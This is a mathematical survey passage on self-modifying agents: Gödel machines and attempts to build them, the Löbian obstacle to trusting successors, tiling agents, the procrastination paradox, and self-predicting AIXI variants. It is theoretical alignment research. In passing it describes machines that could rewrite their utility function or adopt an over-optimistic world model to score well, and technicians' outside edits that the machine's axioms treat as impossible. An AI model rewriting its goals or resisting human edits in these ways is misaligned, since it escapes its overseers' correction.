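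Michael Zhang, a PhD student in Toronto, objects that it feels almost like cheating to assume a searcher that can calculate expected utility. He argues that if a Gödel machine solves general intelligence, building one must be just as hard, and that the difficulty lies in the searcher. His wording is a little too strong, because the searcher only has to prove which of two utilities is higher, and Schmidhuber's version fits into a few lines. But nobody has a searcher that finds useful proofs in a reasonable time, and the objection seems right on that point.

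### A rewrite as a choice of successor

Everitt and colleagues use the Gödel machine as an example of an agent that changes its policy. In their terms, the program text $p$ is a policy name, and the hardware that runs it is the interpretation map $\iota$. The machine selects the same program name at every cycle until *switchprog* installs a different program. It evaluates a rewrite the way an agent with the realistic value function would.

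A Gödel machine may switch to a successor only after proving that it is better, whereas agents in some other models may choose any successor that has a name. If the machine's axioms are true, this proof requirement protects it from the slow decline that Tětek and colleagues found in agents that tolerate small losses, because every rewrite has to raise its expected utility.

Computing time also affects utility, unlike in the model of Everitt and colleagues. A faster program can clean more of the floor before cycle $T$, and designers can also assign a penalty to each instruction. The rewrite takes time too, as with the installation of A.

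Many kinds of successor can therefore qualify. The machine might give the solver a larger share of the processor, or run experiments whose results it expects to use. If it had a lifetime of 100 years, it might spend ten of them building faster hardware. If it received no reward during those ten years, its yearly reward afterwards would have to rise by more than 11 per cent to make this worthwhile. If the best possible behaviour is to repeat one simple action forever, the machine might delete its searcher and most of its other software, much like an agent that accepts the Simpleton Gambit.

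There is no guarantee of how well a Gödel machine will end up performing. The safety theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes an optimal initial policy, but a Gödel machine starts with whatever solver its designers had. Its later policy depends on which proofs it happened to find, so it may pass up an excellent successor that a perfect planner would choose at once.

Schmidhuber's version also leaves out the driver who reads the agent's program. In it, the environment can respond to the machine's outputs, but the program is not one of them. The machine therefore has no basis for proving that it should install a program that pays its debts, unless its designers extend the environment axioms to cover people who can read its code.

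### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on an implementation at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. In their 2011 paper *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, they report that the original specification was awkward to program. Its utility function sums rewards over future cycles without showing which instructions the machine will execute in them, and its target theorem mentions the *switchbit* but not the program it starts.

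They solve both problems with continuations, a standard tool in some programming languages. A continuation represents what a program is going to do next, such as "run A, then run C or D depending on the result of B". The new target theorem compares two of them:

$$u_{\bar s}\big(s, \{\text{wait until } t;\ \text{run } \mathit{switchprog}\}\big) \;>\; u_{\bar s}\big(s, \{\text{carry on as usual}\}\big)$$

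Here $\bar s$ is the machine's present state and $s$ is the state it evaluates. The subscript means that the machine always uses the utility function from its present state. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warn that the machine could otherwise rewrite its utility function in arbitrary ways. It would then have the same flaw as the hedonistic agent, which scores a new goal by that goal's own standard.

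The model of the environment comes from the evaluated state $s$, because the program updates this model as it receives new information. That makes sense for learning, but the formula doesn't appear to exclude a rewrite that installs a far too optimistic model and then scores well under it. A working machine would need a further condition on how *switchprog* may change the model.

The "family" in the title refers to different ways of searching. A machine can generate theorems until one matches the target. It can also start with a candidate, perhaps from compiler optimisation methods, and run both continuations on a copy of its state until one does better or time runs out.

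Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also claim that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Before the first rewrite, the searcher uses a fixed share of the processor, say half, and a computer that is twice as fast makes up for it. But the original program could run at double speed on that computer without the searcher. After the first rewrite, the machine's safety depends on its axioms and utility function. They caution that a badly chosen utility function can lead the machine to turn itself into a poor program.

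In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink described the project's progress. He had a system called Sleight, which lets a running program inspect and change its own code, variables and list of unfinished tasks. A program could do this at about 50 million points per second on an average desktop computer. It could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the underlying system. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

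The Gödel machine was still unfinished in October 2013. Steunebrink was trying to describe, inside a program that Sleight runs, exactly how Sleight runs programs, because the machine needs this description as its hardware axioms. He also expected trouble with theorem provers, which usually assume that the facts they reason about don't change during a proof. In a Gödel machine, these facts include the prover's own state, which changes with every step of the proof.

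Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he wasn't too optimistic about starting an "ultimate algorithm" and waiting for results. He thought people might have to raise such systems somewhat like children, testing them occasionally and correcting them where necessary. He was also working on an architecture designed to grow from a small initial program.

### Unproved improvements, false axioms and outside edits

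By Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and simple enough for a program to list leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of these may be target theorems. Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore the improvements those theorems describe, and that a real machine must also ignore any it can't prove useful within its time and memory. He adds that this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much either if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful.

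Programmers constantly adopt changes that they can't prove are improvements, because the new version did better in tests. A Gödel machine can make some use of test results by recording them with *state2theorem* and proving that, given those results, the new version has the higher expected utility. But its axioms must then specify how likely each result would be under every possibility the machine considers, and it still needs a proof for every change. Systems that simply test changes and keep what works don't need these proofs, but they lose the guarantee that the proofs provide.

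False axioms are more dangerous than missing proofs because they can let the machine prove that a harmful change is beneficial. The machine can replace its axioms, but in Schmidhuber's example it replaces them with theorems that follow from the old ones, which saves time without correcting any mistakes. Observations can reveal a mistake, but they may also introduce a contradiction into the proof. Suppose the hardware axioms imply that a certain bit is 0, but *state2theorem* reads it as 1 because the chip has overheated. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a proof technique could then derive a target theorem for any *switchprog*.

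Schmidhuber's remedy is to describe the hardware in terms of probabilities, which he considers perhaps the most realistic approach because all physical hardware makes errors. If an axiom gives the bit a 99.9 per cent chance of being 0, a reading of 1 is surprising but doesn't contradict the axiom. The machine then has to work with theorems that are only probably true, so the procedure for checking proofs has to change.

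Edits by other people cause the same problem. In the version that Schmidhuber describes in detail, the environment can change only the input $x$ in the machine's memory. If a technician installs an update, the machine could not have predicted it, because its axioms imply that $p$ stays the same until *switchprog* changes it. When the machine next reads its own code, what it finds contradicts those axioms. The general formula for the next state does let the environment affect all of $s$, so designers could add an axiom about how technicians behave. They would then need a forecast of what the world will do to the machine's program, something like Orseau and Ring's $\rho$ for the space-embedded agent, and they would have to write it down before they switched the machine on.

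## Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

A Gödel machine that rewrites itself will usually keep a proof searcher so that the new version can make further changes. The old version then has to judge decisions based on proofs that nobody has found yet. It could trust these decisions if it could prove that the successor will act only on proofs and that whatever the successor proves is true. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described why an agent generally can't prove this about a successor that uses the same proof system. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

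*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies the obstacle in an agent that treats its future versions as part of the environment, as in Orseau and Ring's work.

### An agent that needs a proof to leave its default

The agent makes one observation $o$ and takes one action $a$. The action includes the state in which the agent leaves its own memory, so installing a new program and keeping the old one are both ordinary actions. $EU(o,a)$ is the expected utility of taking $a$ after observing $o$. The agent needs only a definition of this number that it can use in proofs, and never has to calculate its value.

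A fallback policy $\pi_{fb}$ supplies a default action for every observation. The agent also has a suggester, a clever program that its designers don't fully trust. The approval rule works as follows:

1. The suggester returns an action $a$ and a proof, in some theory $T$, that $EU(o,a) \geq EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$.
2. A verifier checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the agent takes $a$. Otherwise it takes the default action $\pi_{fb}(o)$.

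$T$ could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If everything $T$ proves is true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, which can be to do nothing. A LessWrong discussion, *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, calls such agents meliorizers because they improve on a fallback instead of finding the best strategy.

Now let the suggested action install a new version, with its own theory $T'$, suggester and fallback policy. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, expects to find the hallway clear with probability 0.6 and blocked with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.1, someone opens its case and its program no longer determines what it does. The new fallback policy is worth 0.7 in a clear hallway and 0.4 in a blocked one, and an opened case is worth 0.2. If the new version always used its fallback, installing it would be worth

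$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56.$$

The old default action is worth 0.5, so the installation is justified if the new version never does worse than its own fallback. Writing $\pi'$ for the new version's policy and $EU'$ for expected utility at the next step, the robot has to prove that

$$EU'(o',\pi'(o')) \geq EU'(o',\pi'_{fb}(o')) \quad \text{for every observation } o'.$$

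The designers used the same argument to justify the first version. But they could rely on their belief that $T$ proves only true statements, while the robot has to carry out the whole argument inside $T$.

### Löb's theorem

Let $T \vdash \varphi$ mean that $T$ proves $\varphi$, and let $\Box_T\varphi$ be the statement "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$". For any theory $T$ that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, Löb's theorem states:

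$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box_T\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

If a theory proves that $\varphi$ is true whenever $\varphi$ is provable in the theory, then the theory already proves $\varphi$. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can show that its own proofs of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove the statement.

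The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself and means "if $L$ is provable, then $\varphi$". With $\Box$ short for $\Box_T$, it runs as follows:

1. By construction, $T \vdash L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to \varphi)$.
2. If $L$ is provable, then $\Box L \to \varphi$ is provable too, by line 1.
3. If $L$ is provable, then $\Box L$ is also provable, because $T$ can check a proof of $L$.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together make $\varphi$ provable. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so $T \vdash \Box L \to \Box\varphi$.
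5. By assumption, $T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Hence $T \vdash \Box L \to \varphi$.
6. By line 1, the last statement is equivalent to $L$, so $T \vdash L$.
7. Since $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L$, and line 5 then gives $T \vdash \varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

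The argument needs only a few properties of provability, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that standard logics of knowledge and belief assume the same ones. These logics underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. Logics of knowledge usually include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If such a logic also allows sentences like $L$, this axiom supplies Löb's assumption for every $\varphi$, so the logic proves every sentence, including contradictions. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this.

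### Where the approval argument fails

The robot can now try to prove that its successor never does worse than the new fallback:

1. By reading the successor's code, the robot can prove that after any observation $o'$ the successor takes either its fallback action or some action $a'$ backed by a proof in $T'$.
2. If the successor takes its fallback action, it does exactly as well as its fallback.
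3. Otherwise there is a proof in $T'$ of the statement $\varphi(o',a')$, which says that $a'$ is at least as good as the fallback action after $o'$.
4. To conclude that $a'$ really is at least as good, the robot needs $T \vdash \Box_{T'}\varphi(o',a') \to \varphi(o',a')$. It doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs this for every observation and action.
5. If the successor uses the same theory, $T' = T$, this is the assumption in Löb's theorem. So $T$ already proves $\varphi(o',a')$ for every observation and action.
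6. $T$ therefore proves that no action is worse than the new fallback. If driving down the stairs is worse than returning to the dock, $T$ has proved something false.

A theory that proves only true statements therefore can't supply step 4, so the robot can't approve the successor this way, even if the successor is safe.

The robot could get around step 4 by working out and checking every choice the successor would make. But then it would have to do all the successor's thinking in advance, and a successor that is better at finding good actions would be of little use. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean Principle therefore requires an account of how the first agent can trust the second when it can't predict exactly what the second will do. They called agents that approve very similar successors "tiling agents", because the design repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor.

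### The button that no version presses

Fallenstein and Soares show what goes wrong if designers simply add step 4 to the theory as an axiom. In their example, an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed once, no matter when. At each step it can press the button, or wait and face the same situation at the next step with the same program. Pressing is worth 1 and is also the fallback action. Waiting is worth whatever the next version's choice is worth.

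With the extra axiom, the agent can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. The next version will either press the button or wait. If it presses, waiting now is worth 1. If it waits, it has a proof in $T$ that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and by the axiom this proof is correct. So waiting now is worth 1 in both cases, and the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way and waits too, so none of them presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

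Each version of the agent relies on the next version's reasoning being right, but no version ever does the task, so all of them are wrong. This informal argument doesn't depend on the details of formal logic, so any agent that trusts its successors' reasoning enough will probably have a similar problem.

The argument fails if delay reduces the value of pressing. For example, if each step of waiting reduces that value by a tenth, waiting is worth at most 0.9, while pressing immediately is worth 1, so the assurance that a later version will press no longer justifies waiting. But the theory with the added axiom is still inconsistent, so every statement is provable in it, including that the agent should wait.

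An agent that uses plain ZFC can't make the argument if ZFC is consistent. Its suggester finds no acceptable proof, so the agent falls back on pressing the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents a disaster here, and a good way around it would have to keep this protection.

### Handing over to a weaker proof system

The simplest way round the obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axioms

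$$\Box_{T_n}\varphi(k) \to \varphi(k) \quad \text{for every formula } \varphi \text{ and every number } k.$$

An agent using $T_7$ can then trust the proofs of a successor using $T_6$, which can trust those of a successor using $T_5$, and so on. All these theories are consistent if we assume ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite number whose existence also implies that ZFC is consistent.

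However, an agent that starts with $T_7$ can justify only seven rewrites this way. Designers could start with $T_{1000}$, but they would have to choose the number in advance, and every successor would still reason with a weaker theory than its predecessor. If the agent treats each of its own later decisions as that of a successor, it needs a new level to justify relying on each one, so the levels run out quickly.

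| Theories in use | What happens to the button |
|---|---|
| One theory with the trust axiom added | Every version waits |
| ZFC in every version | The first version presses it |
| $T_7$ first, then $T_6$, and so on to $T_0$ | Versions may wait seven times, and the eighth presses it |

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory $T_n$ proves that the next, $T_{n+1}$, is right about every statement of the form "for all $\ell$, $\psi(k,\ell)$", where a program can check each single case of $\psi$. For example, if the environment is computable, a program can check "Up to time $\ell$, the agent doesn't destroy the world" for each $\ell$. All the theories prove only true statements, and $n$ can increase without limit, so an agent can justify any number of rewrites.

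The agents in this construction can trust their successors only about claims that a finite calculation would refute if they were false. A comparison of expected utilities doesn't obviously have this form, so Fallenstein and Soares rewrite it for utility that arrives over time. Let $\gamma_t$ be the weight of step $t$, and let $EU(o,a,t)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the utility the agent expects at that step. Action $a$ is at least as good as the fallback action $b$ exactly if, for all whole numbers $M$ and $N$,

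$$\sum_{t=0}^{M}\gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t) + \sum_{t=M+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\geq\; \sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma_t\,EU(o,b,t).$$

The left side assumes that $a$ earns full utility after step $M$, and the right side assumes that $b$ earns nothing after step $N$. If $a$ is worse, the left side is smaller than the right for some $M$ and $N$. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an action that earns nothing in its first two steps is worth at most 1/4. If the fallback earns 1 in its first step, it is worth at least 1/2, which refutes the claim.

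This works only if the utilities, the weights and the sum of the weights are rational numbers that a program can compute. The trust also doesn't extend to claims like "some version will eventually press the button", which no finite wait could refute. This is an advantage in the button example, but the construction doesn't help an agent whose goal has this form. Each theory is also still weaker than the one before in at least one respect, since $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, while $T_{n+1}$ can't prove its own consistency.

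Another construction, Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, keeps the same theory from one agent to the next. The theory contains a symbol $\kappa$ for a number whose value it does not specify. Roughly, when an agent learns that its successor has proved something about $\kappa$ steps, it may conclude the same about $\kappa - 1$ steps. This is enough because the agent's own action accounts for the other step. According to the LessWrong discussion, such an agent can always approve another like itself and never discovers the value of $\kappa$. However, designers have to express its goals in terms of a limited number of steps.

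*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a different approach, which is to let the successor think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean that some parts of its code are off limits. The paper also offers a solution that doesn't need this restriction and instead adds a separate notion of assertibility to the theory.

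### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor (2025) proposes in *Working through a small tiling result* that an agent should prove that a safety proof will exist for each later successor, instead of proving directly that all of them are safe. He credits the basic idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier. In his example, a program receives either an offer of chocolate or the code of a possible successor. The program should accept the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors it accepts.

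A first attempt is to call a program good if every such chain keeps accepting chocolate, and to write a program that accepts only provably good successors. That program can't prove that it is good itself, because it would have to prove that every provably good program is good, including programs that refuse chocolate. By Löb's theorem, its theory would then be inconsistent.

Payor redefines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in this same sense. His program still accepts exactly the successors that are provably good. Proving that it is good is now trivial, because the proof only has to show that every successor it accepts is provably good. The program can therefore accept a copy of itself, as well as the program from the first attempt.

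The new definition implies real safety only if the theory's proofs are correct, and the program still can't prove that they are. It also rejects a program that accepts successors after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists. Payor calls the method brittle because the definition must precisely match the way the program searches for proofs.

The method also fails for the button if we adapt the definition in the obvious way, so that a program is good if it presses the button or hands over to a provably good successor. A program that always waits and hands over to itself is then good exactly if it is provably good. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves that this program is good, although it never presses the button. The chocolate example avoids this because every program in the chain must itself accept the chocolate.

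### Does the obstacle stop the Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines run into the Löbian obstacle, even though Schmidhuber's target theorem doesn't refer to consistency. The theorem is that switching to a new program has higher utility than carrying on. They treat a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. When it considers rewriting itself as another Gödel machine with the same theory, it can't prove that the new machine's theory is consistent. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider that undesirable.

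Their second argument is that the machine can't prove that switching to a given rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. The machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, it can find a "proof" for any rewrite, so if it carries on, it might by luck install the best program there is. The machine can't rule this out.

Schmidhuber's definition also allows a milder reading. If the successor is an exact copy that takes no time to install, the two utilities in the target theorem are equal, so the relaxed theorem, which uses $\geq$, is easy to prove without any claim about consistency. The obstacle also doesn't affect a rewrite that deletes the proof searcher and presses a lever for the maximum reward forever, because even a lucky discovery couldn't earn more than the maximum, and the new program won't act on any further proofs.

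The two readings conflict over rewrites such as a faster proof searcher, which Schmidhuber expected to be easy to justify. If the axioms are inconsistent, a faster searcher may find a harmful rewrite sooner, and Fallenstein and Soares seem to be right that the machine can't rule this out in general. The obstacle may therefore block rewrites that would make a Gödel machine better at improving itself, but not those whose value doesn't depend on later proofs. However, Fallenstein and Soares argue informally and don't prove a theorem about Schmidhuber's formalism.

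### Trust without certainty

Löb's theorem is about proof, and in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* likewise describes it as plausible, though still a conjecture, that a reasoner whose estimates remain open to revision could trust itself. Such a reasoner would change its estimate of a claim when it got evidence that a good argument for the claim exists, even before anyone produced the argument. But probabilities don't automatically solve the problem of the button. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle led to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

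Demski and colleagues define trust without mentioning proofs, saying that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other agent, given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before their latest observation. In the desert example, an updateless agent pays the driver once it reaches town because, before he stopped, it would have wanted to commit to paying. It can therefore get the ride without installing a special program.

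In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, because a policy without modifications can produce the same behaviour. Everitt and colleagues' result for perfect planners holds for the same reason. The driver meets the condition on outward behaviour because he cares only about whether the program will pay, but Omega in Botworld doesn't, because it requires a particular text in particular registers. Demski and colleagues find this version unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision, leaving no later ones to trust.

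In another version, the agent chooses one action at a time, so it doesn't know its later actions in advance. This can cause a coordination problem. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and pays \$10 for green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks its other choice will be red with probability $p$, red is worth $5p$ and green $10(1-p)$, so it picks red whenever $p$ is above 2/3. This agent has a reason to modify itself, and the theorem for this version has to assume that such problems don't arise.

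The theorem also assumes that each modification fixes exactly one other choice and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must know its own decision rule and expect its later choice to be at least as good as the best action it could fix now. Otherwise, it could gain by modifying itself. For example, if it currently values cleaning the kitchen tomorrow at 0.7 but expects tomorrow's choice to be worth only 0.65 because it might make a mistake, it gains 0.05 by committing to the kitchen today. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean Principle.

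*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption. It finds that an error in the agent's estimate carries over to the result without growing, so the agent in the example could prefer a modification by at most 0.05. The preference disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for every choice that a modification could fix.

The agent in these theorems must also reason about its own probabilities, which is hard for a real program with limited computing time. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Roughly, it requires that no easily computed betting strategy can make unlimited money from the reasoner's probabilities. Payor describes logical induction's result on self-trust in the discussion below his post.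 If the reasoner learns that its future self will give a statement probability $p$, its own probability for that statement tends towards $p$ over time.

This guarantee is much closer to the trust an agent needs than anything Löb's theorem allows, but it holds only in the limit. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a particular problem for updateless agents because they judge their actions by those beliefs. Demski and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to combine logical induction with updatelessness produced a poor decision theory and no tiling theorem. They conjecture that further conditions on the beliefs would help.

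### Approval on weaker evidence

Developers who accept a new version based on tests rather than a proof run some risk of error, and this risk can accumulate over a long chain of successors. If each version has a 0.1 per cent chance of approving an unsafe successor, and the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 approvals in a row are all safe is about 37 per cent.

A reader of Payor's post suggested reducing the permitted risk with each generation. If the first approval is allowed a 1 per cent chance of failure, and each later approval half the chance of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent, however long the chain. Payor replied that an agent also needs a reason to trust the probabilities themselves.

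*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a self-modifying system with a fixed error budget. A statistical test has to approve each change, and the system records a certificate that people can check later. The underlying model stays frozen, and the agent may change only the software around it and a small add-on that steers the model. The test can therefore select only among behaviours the frozen model can already produce.

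## Can an agent be uncertain about its own policy?

Everitt and colleagues proposed, as a next step, an agent that has to learn what its own modifications do. Such an agent needs beliefs about its later actions that it can correct from experience. Several theorists have built agents with such beliefs, but in most of their models the agent's actions don't select its successor.

### Predicting one's own next move

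AIXI plans its later actions by taking a maximum at every future step, and never predicts them. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, which keeps only the first maximum and replaces the others with predictions of its own actions. The idea came from programs such as MuZero, which search for a good move and train a network to predict the moves that the search will pick.

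Self-AIXI has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies it might be following. Each policy $\pi$ has a weight $\omega$, which the agent updates by observing its own actions:

$$\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}), \qquad \omega(\pi \mid h_{1:t}) = \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

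It then takes the action that looks best if $\zeta$ makes all the later choices:

$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}\,a).$$

Suppose the agent that can either work, for an expected 0.5 per step, or rest is unsure which of two policies it follows. Under one it works on 90 per cent of steps, and under the other on 10 per cent. It gives them equal weight at first. Working is the better choice now, so the agent works. Its forecast that it will work at the next step rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and after a second working step to 0.89. The agent always works, but its forecast never passes 0.9 because it follows neither policy. With the forecast near 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.9, it values its future at about 4.55, when the true figure is 5.

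The convergence proof therefore assumes that the policies in the mixture include $\pi_S$ itself. Catt and colleagues show that under this assumption $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent's actions. The best next action then can't be much better than what the forecast already expects, since the forecast expects the agent to take it. It remains to show that if no single change of action helps much, no change of policy does either. If the expected gain from one step is below $\beta$, the expected total shortfall is below

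$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ limits how much larger the shortfall can be after an action the agent doesn't take than after one it does. Suppose values are scaled to be at most 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.01$. The bound is 0.1 if $\alpha = 0$, but it is 1 if $\alpha = 0.1$, which guarantees nothing.

Catt and colleagues call a policy "sensible off-policy" if $\alpha$ is small enough for the bound to work. They conjecture that Self-AIXI's policy meets this condition except in exotic cases. If it does, the expected performance gap between Self-AIXI and AIXI, measured under their shared beliefs about the environment, shrinks to zero on the histories Self-AIXI produces. To extend this result to the true environment, they also assume that Self-AIXI comes to predict correctly what would happen under AIXI's policy, which it may never have tried. In experiments with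 computable approximations of both agents, the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in two.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the off-policy condition essentially assumes the conclusion. His example is an agent on an island who would prefer to be on the next one. Let staying be worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. The agent swims well, but it assigns a probability of only 0.4 to choosing to swim once it is in the water, because it has never seen itself there. Jumping in is then worth 0.4, so the agent stays. If it jumped, it would swim, but because it stays, it never observes this and never corrects its belief. AIXI, with the same beliefs about the water, would jump because it plans the jump and the swim together.

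### An oracle for questions about oneself

It isn't obvious that any class of policies can contain $\pi_S$. Adding $\pi_S$ to the mixture changes $\zeta$, and $\pi_S$ depends on $\zeta$, so the agent may no longer follow the policy that was added. Another problem is that a program could predict its own action and do the opposite.

Reflective oracles solve both problems. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult and that answers questions no ordinary program could. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, use one that takes a machine $M$, an input $x$ and a probability $p$, and answers 1 or 0 by these rules:

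$$P(M(x) = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is } 1$$

$$P(M(x) = 0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is } 0$$

If neither rule applies, the oracle may answer at random. The machine $M$ may itself consult the oracle and toss coins.

Suppose a robot asks an oracle whether its probability of turning left is above one half, then turns right if the oracle answers 1 (yes) and left if it answers 0 (no). If the robot turned left more than half the time, the oracle would always answer 1 and the robot would always turn right. If it turned left less than half the time, the oracle would always answer 0 and the robot would always turn left. So the robot must turn left exactly half the time, and the oracle must answer 1 or 0 with equal probability. The robot can then do the opposite of each answer without contradiction.

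A machine can also use the oracle to estimate a probability to any precision. If the robot turns left with probability 0.3, asking about 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125 in turn narrows the probability to between 0.25 and 0.3125, and each further question halves the interval.

Reflective AIXI is a machine with access to the oracle, and so are the environments it considers possible. The agent and its environment are therefore equally hard to compute, and the agent's hypotheses include a world that contains another reflective AIXI. Fallenstein and colleagues report that once such agents learn that they share a world, they roughly play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

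No real machine has a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a program can approximate one. The program's guesses approach the oracle's answer probabilities, though nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves the same kind of result only for a version of AIXI that may fall slightly short of the best value.

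*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles to fill the first gap in the theory of Self-AIXI. Its policy class consists of all the policies that a machine with the oracle can compute. This class contains a Self-AIXI policy for a mixture $\zeta$ that gives weight to every policy in the class, provided the agent may choose at random between equally good actions. The paper does not prove the off-policy condition.

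### Actions and percepts as one sequence

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. The agent Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI is placed inside its world more directly, because it treats the whole history, including its own actions, as a single string that some program might be printing.

Joint AIXI's belief is a weighted sum over hypotheses $\nu_i$ that each generate complete histories:

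$$\xi_U(h_{1:t}) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h_{1:t}).$$

Joint AIXI predicts each percept with the conditional probability $\xi_U(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)$ and uses these predictions to plan ahead much as AIXI does. Unlike AIXI, whose hypotheses take actions as inputs without predicting them, joint AIXI also treats an action as evidence and gives more weight to hypotheses that assigned it a higher probability.

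Joint AIXI's choices may be harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

The example uses a very simple environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the percept is a reward equal to the action, so $e_t = a_t$. Yet there is an infinite sequence of actions on which joint AIXI never permanently learns this rule, because its probability for the correct percept falls below some fixed level under 1 infinitely often. Ten drops to 0.5 would reduce the probability of the whole percept sequence by a factor of more than 1,000, and with infinitely many drops it approaches zero. By contrast, AIXI's own mixture always gives the correct percepts at least a fixed positive probability, because one of its hypotheses is the rule $e_t = a_t$, which doesn't have to predict the actions.

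Normalising the probabilities is a small change that helps a great deal. As in AIXI's mixture, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, so each is divided by their sum. If the correct percept has probability 0.60 and the wrong one 0.01, the normalised probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised version learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the adversary picks.

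Together, the two theorems show that the original version fails in the copying example because it loses probability to programs that print nothing more. It doesn't come to expect the wrong percept, since that percept's share goes to zero after normalisation. Wyeth and Hutter think normalising is unlikely to work when percepts are partly random, as when a floor yields dirt with probability 0.6, but the question is open.

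The negative theorem also doesn't show that joint AIXI fails when it picks its own actions. The adversary's sequence can't be computable, but in the copying environment the best action is always 1, and an agent that settled on it would produce a sequence that a very short program can print. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

A reflective oracle removes the need for the adversary, because the agent's hypotheses then include its own behaviour. Wyeth combines the oracle with a joint belief and one-step planning, and calls the result self-reflective AIXI. He finds that in this setting the probabilities that joint and separate beliefs give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. The choice between them therefore matters much less than it does without the oracle.

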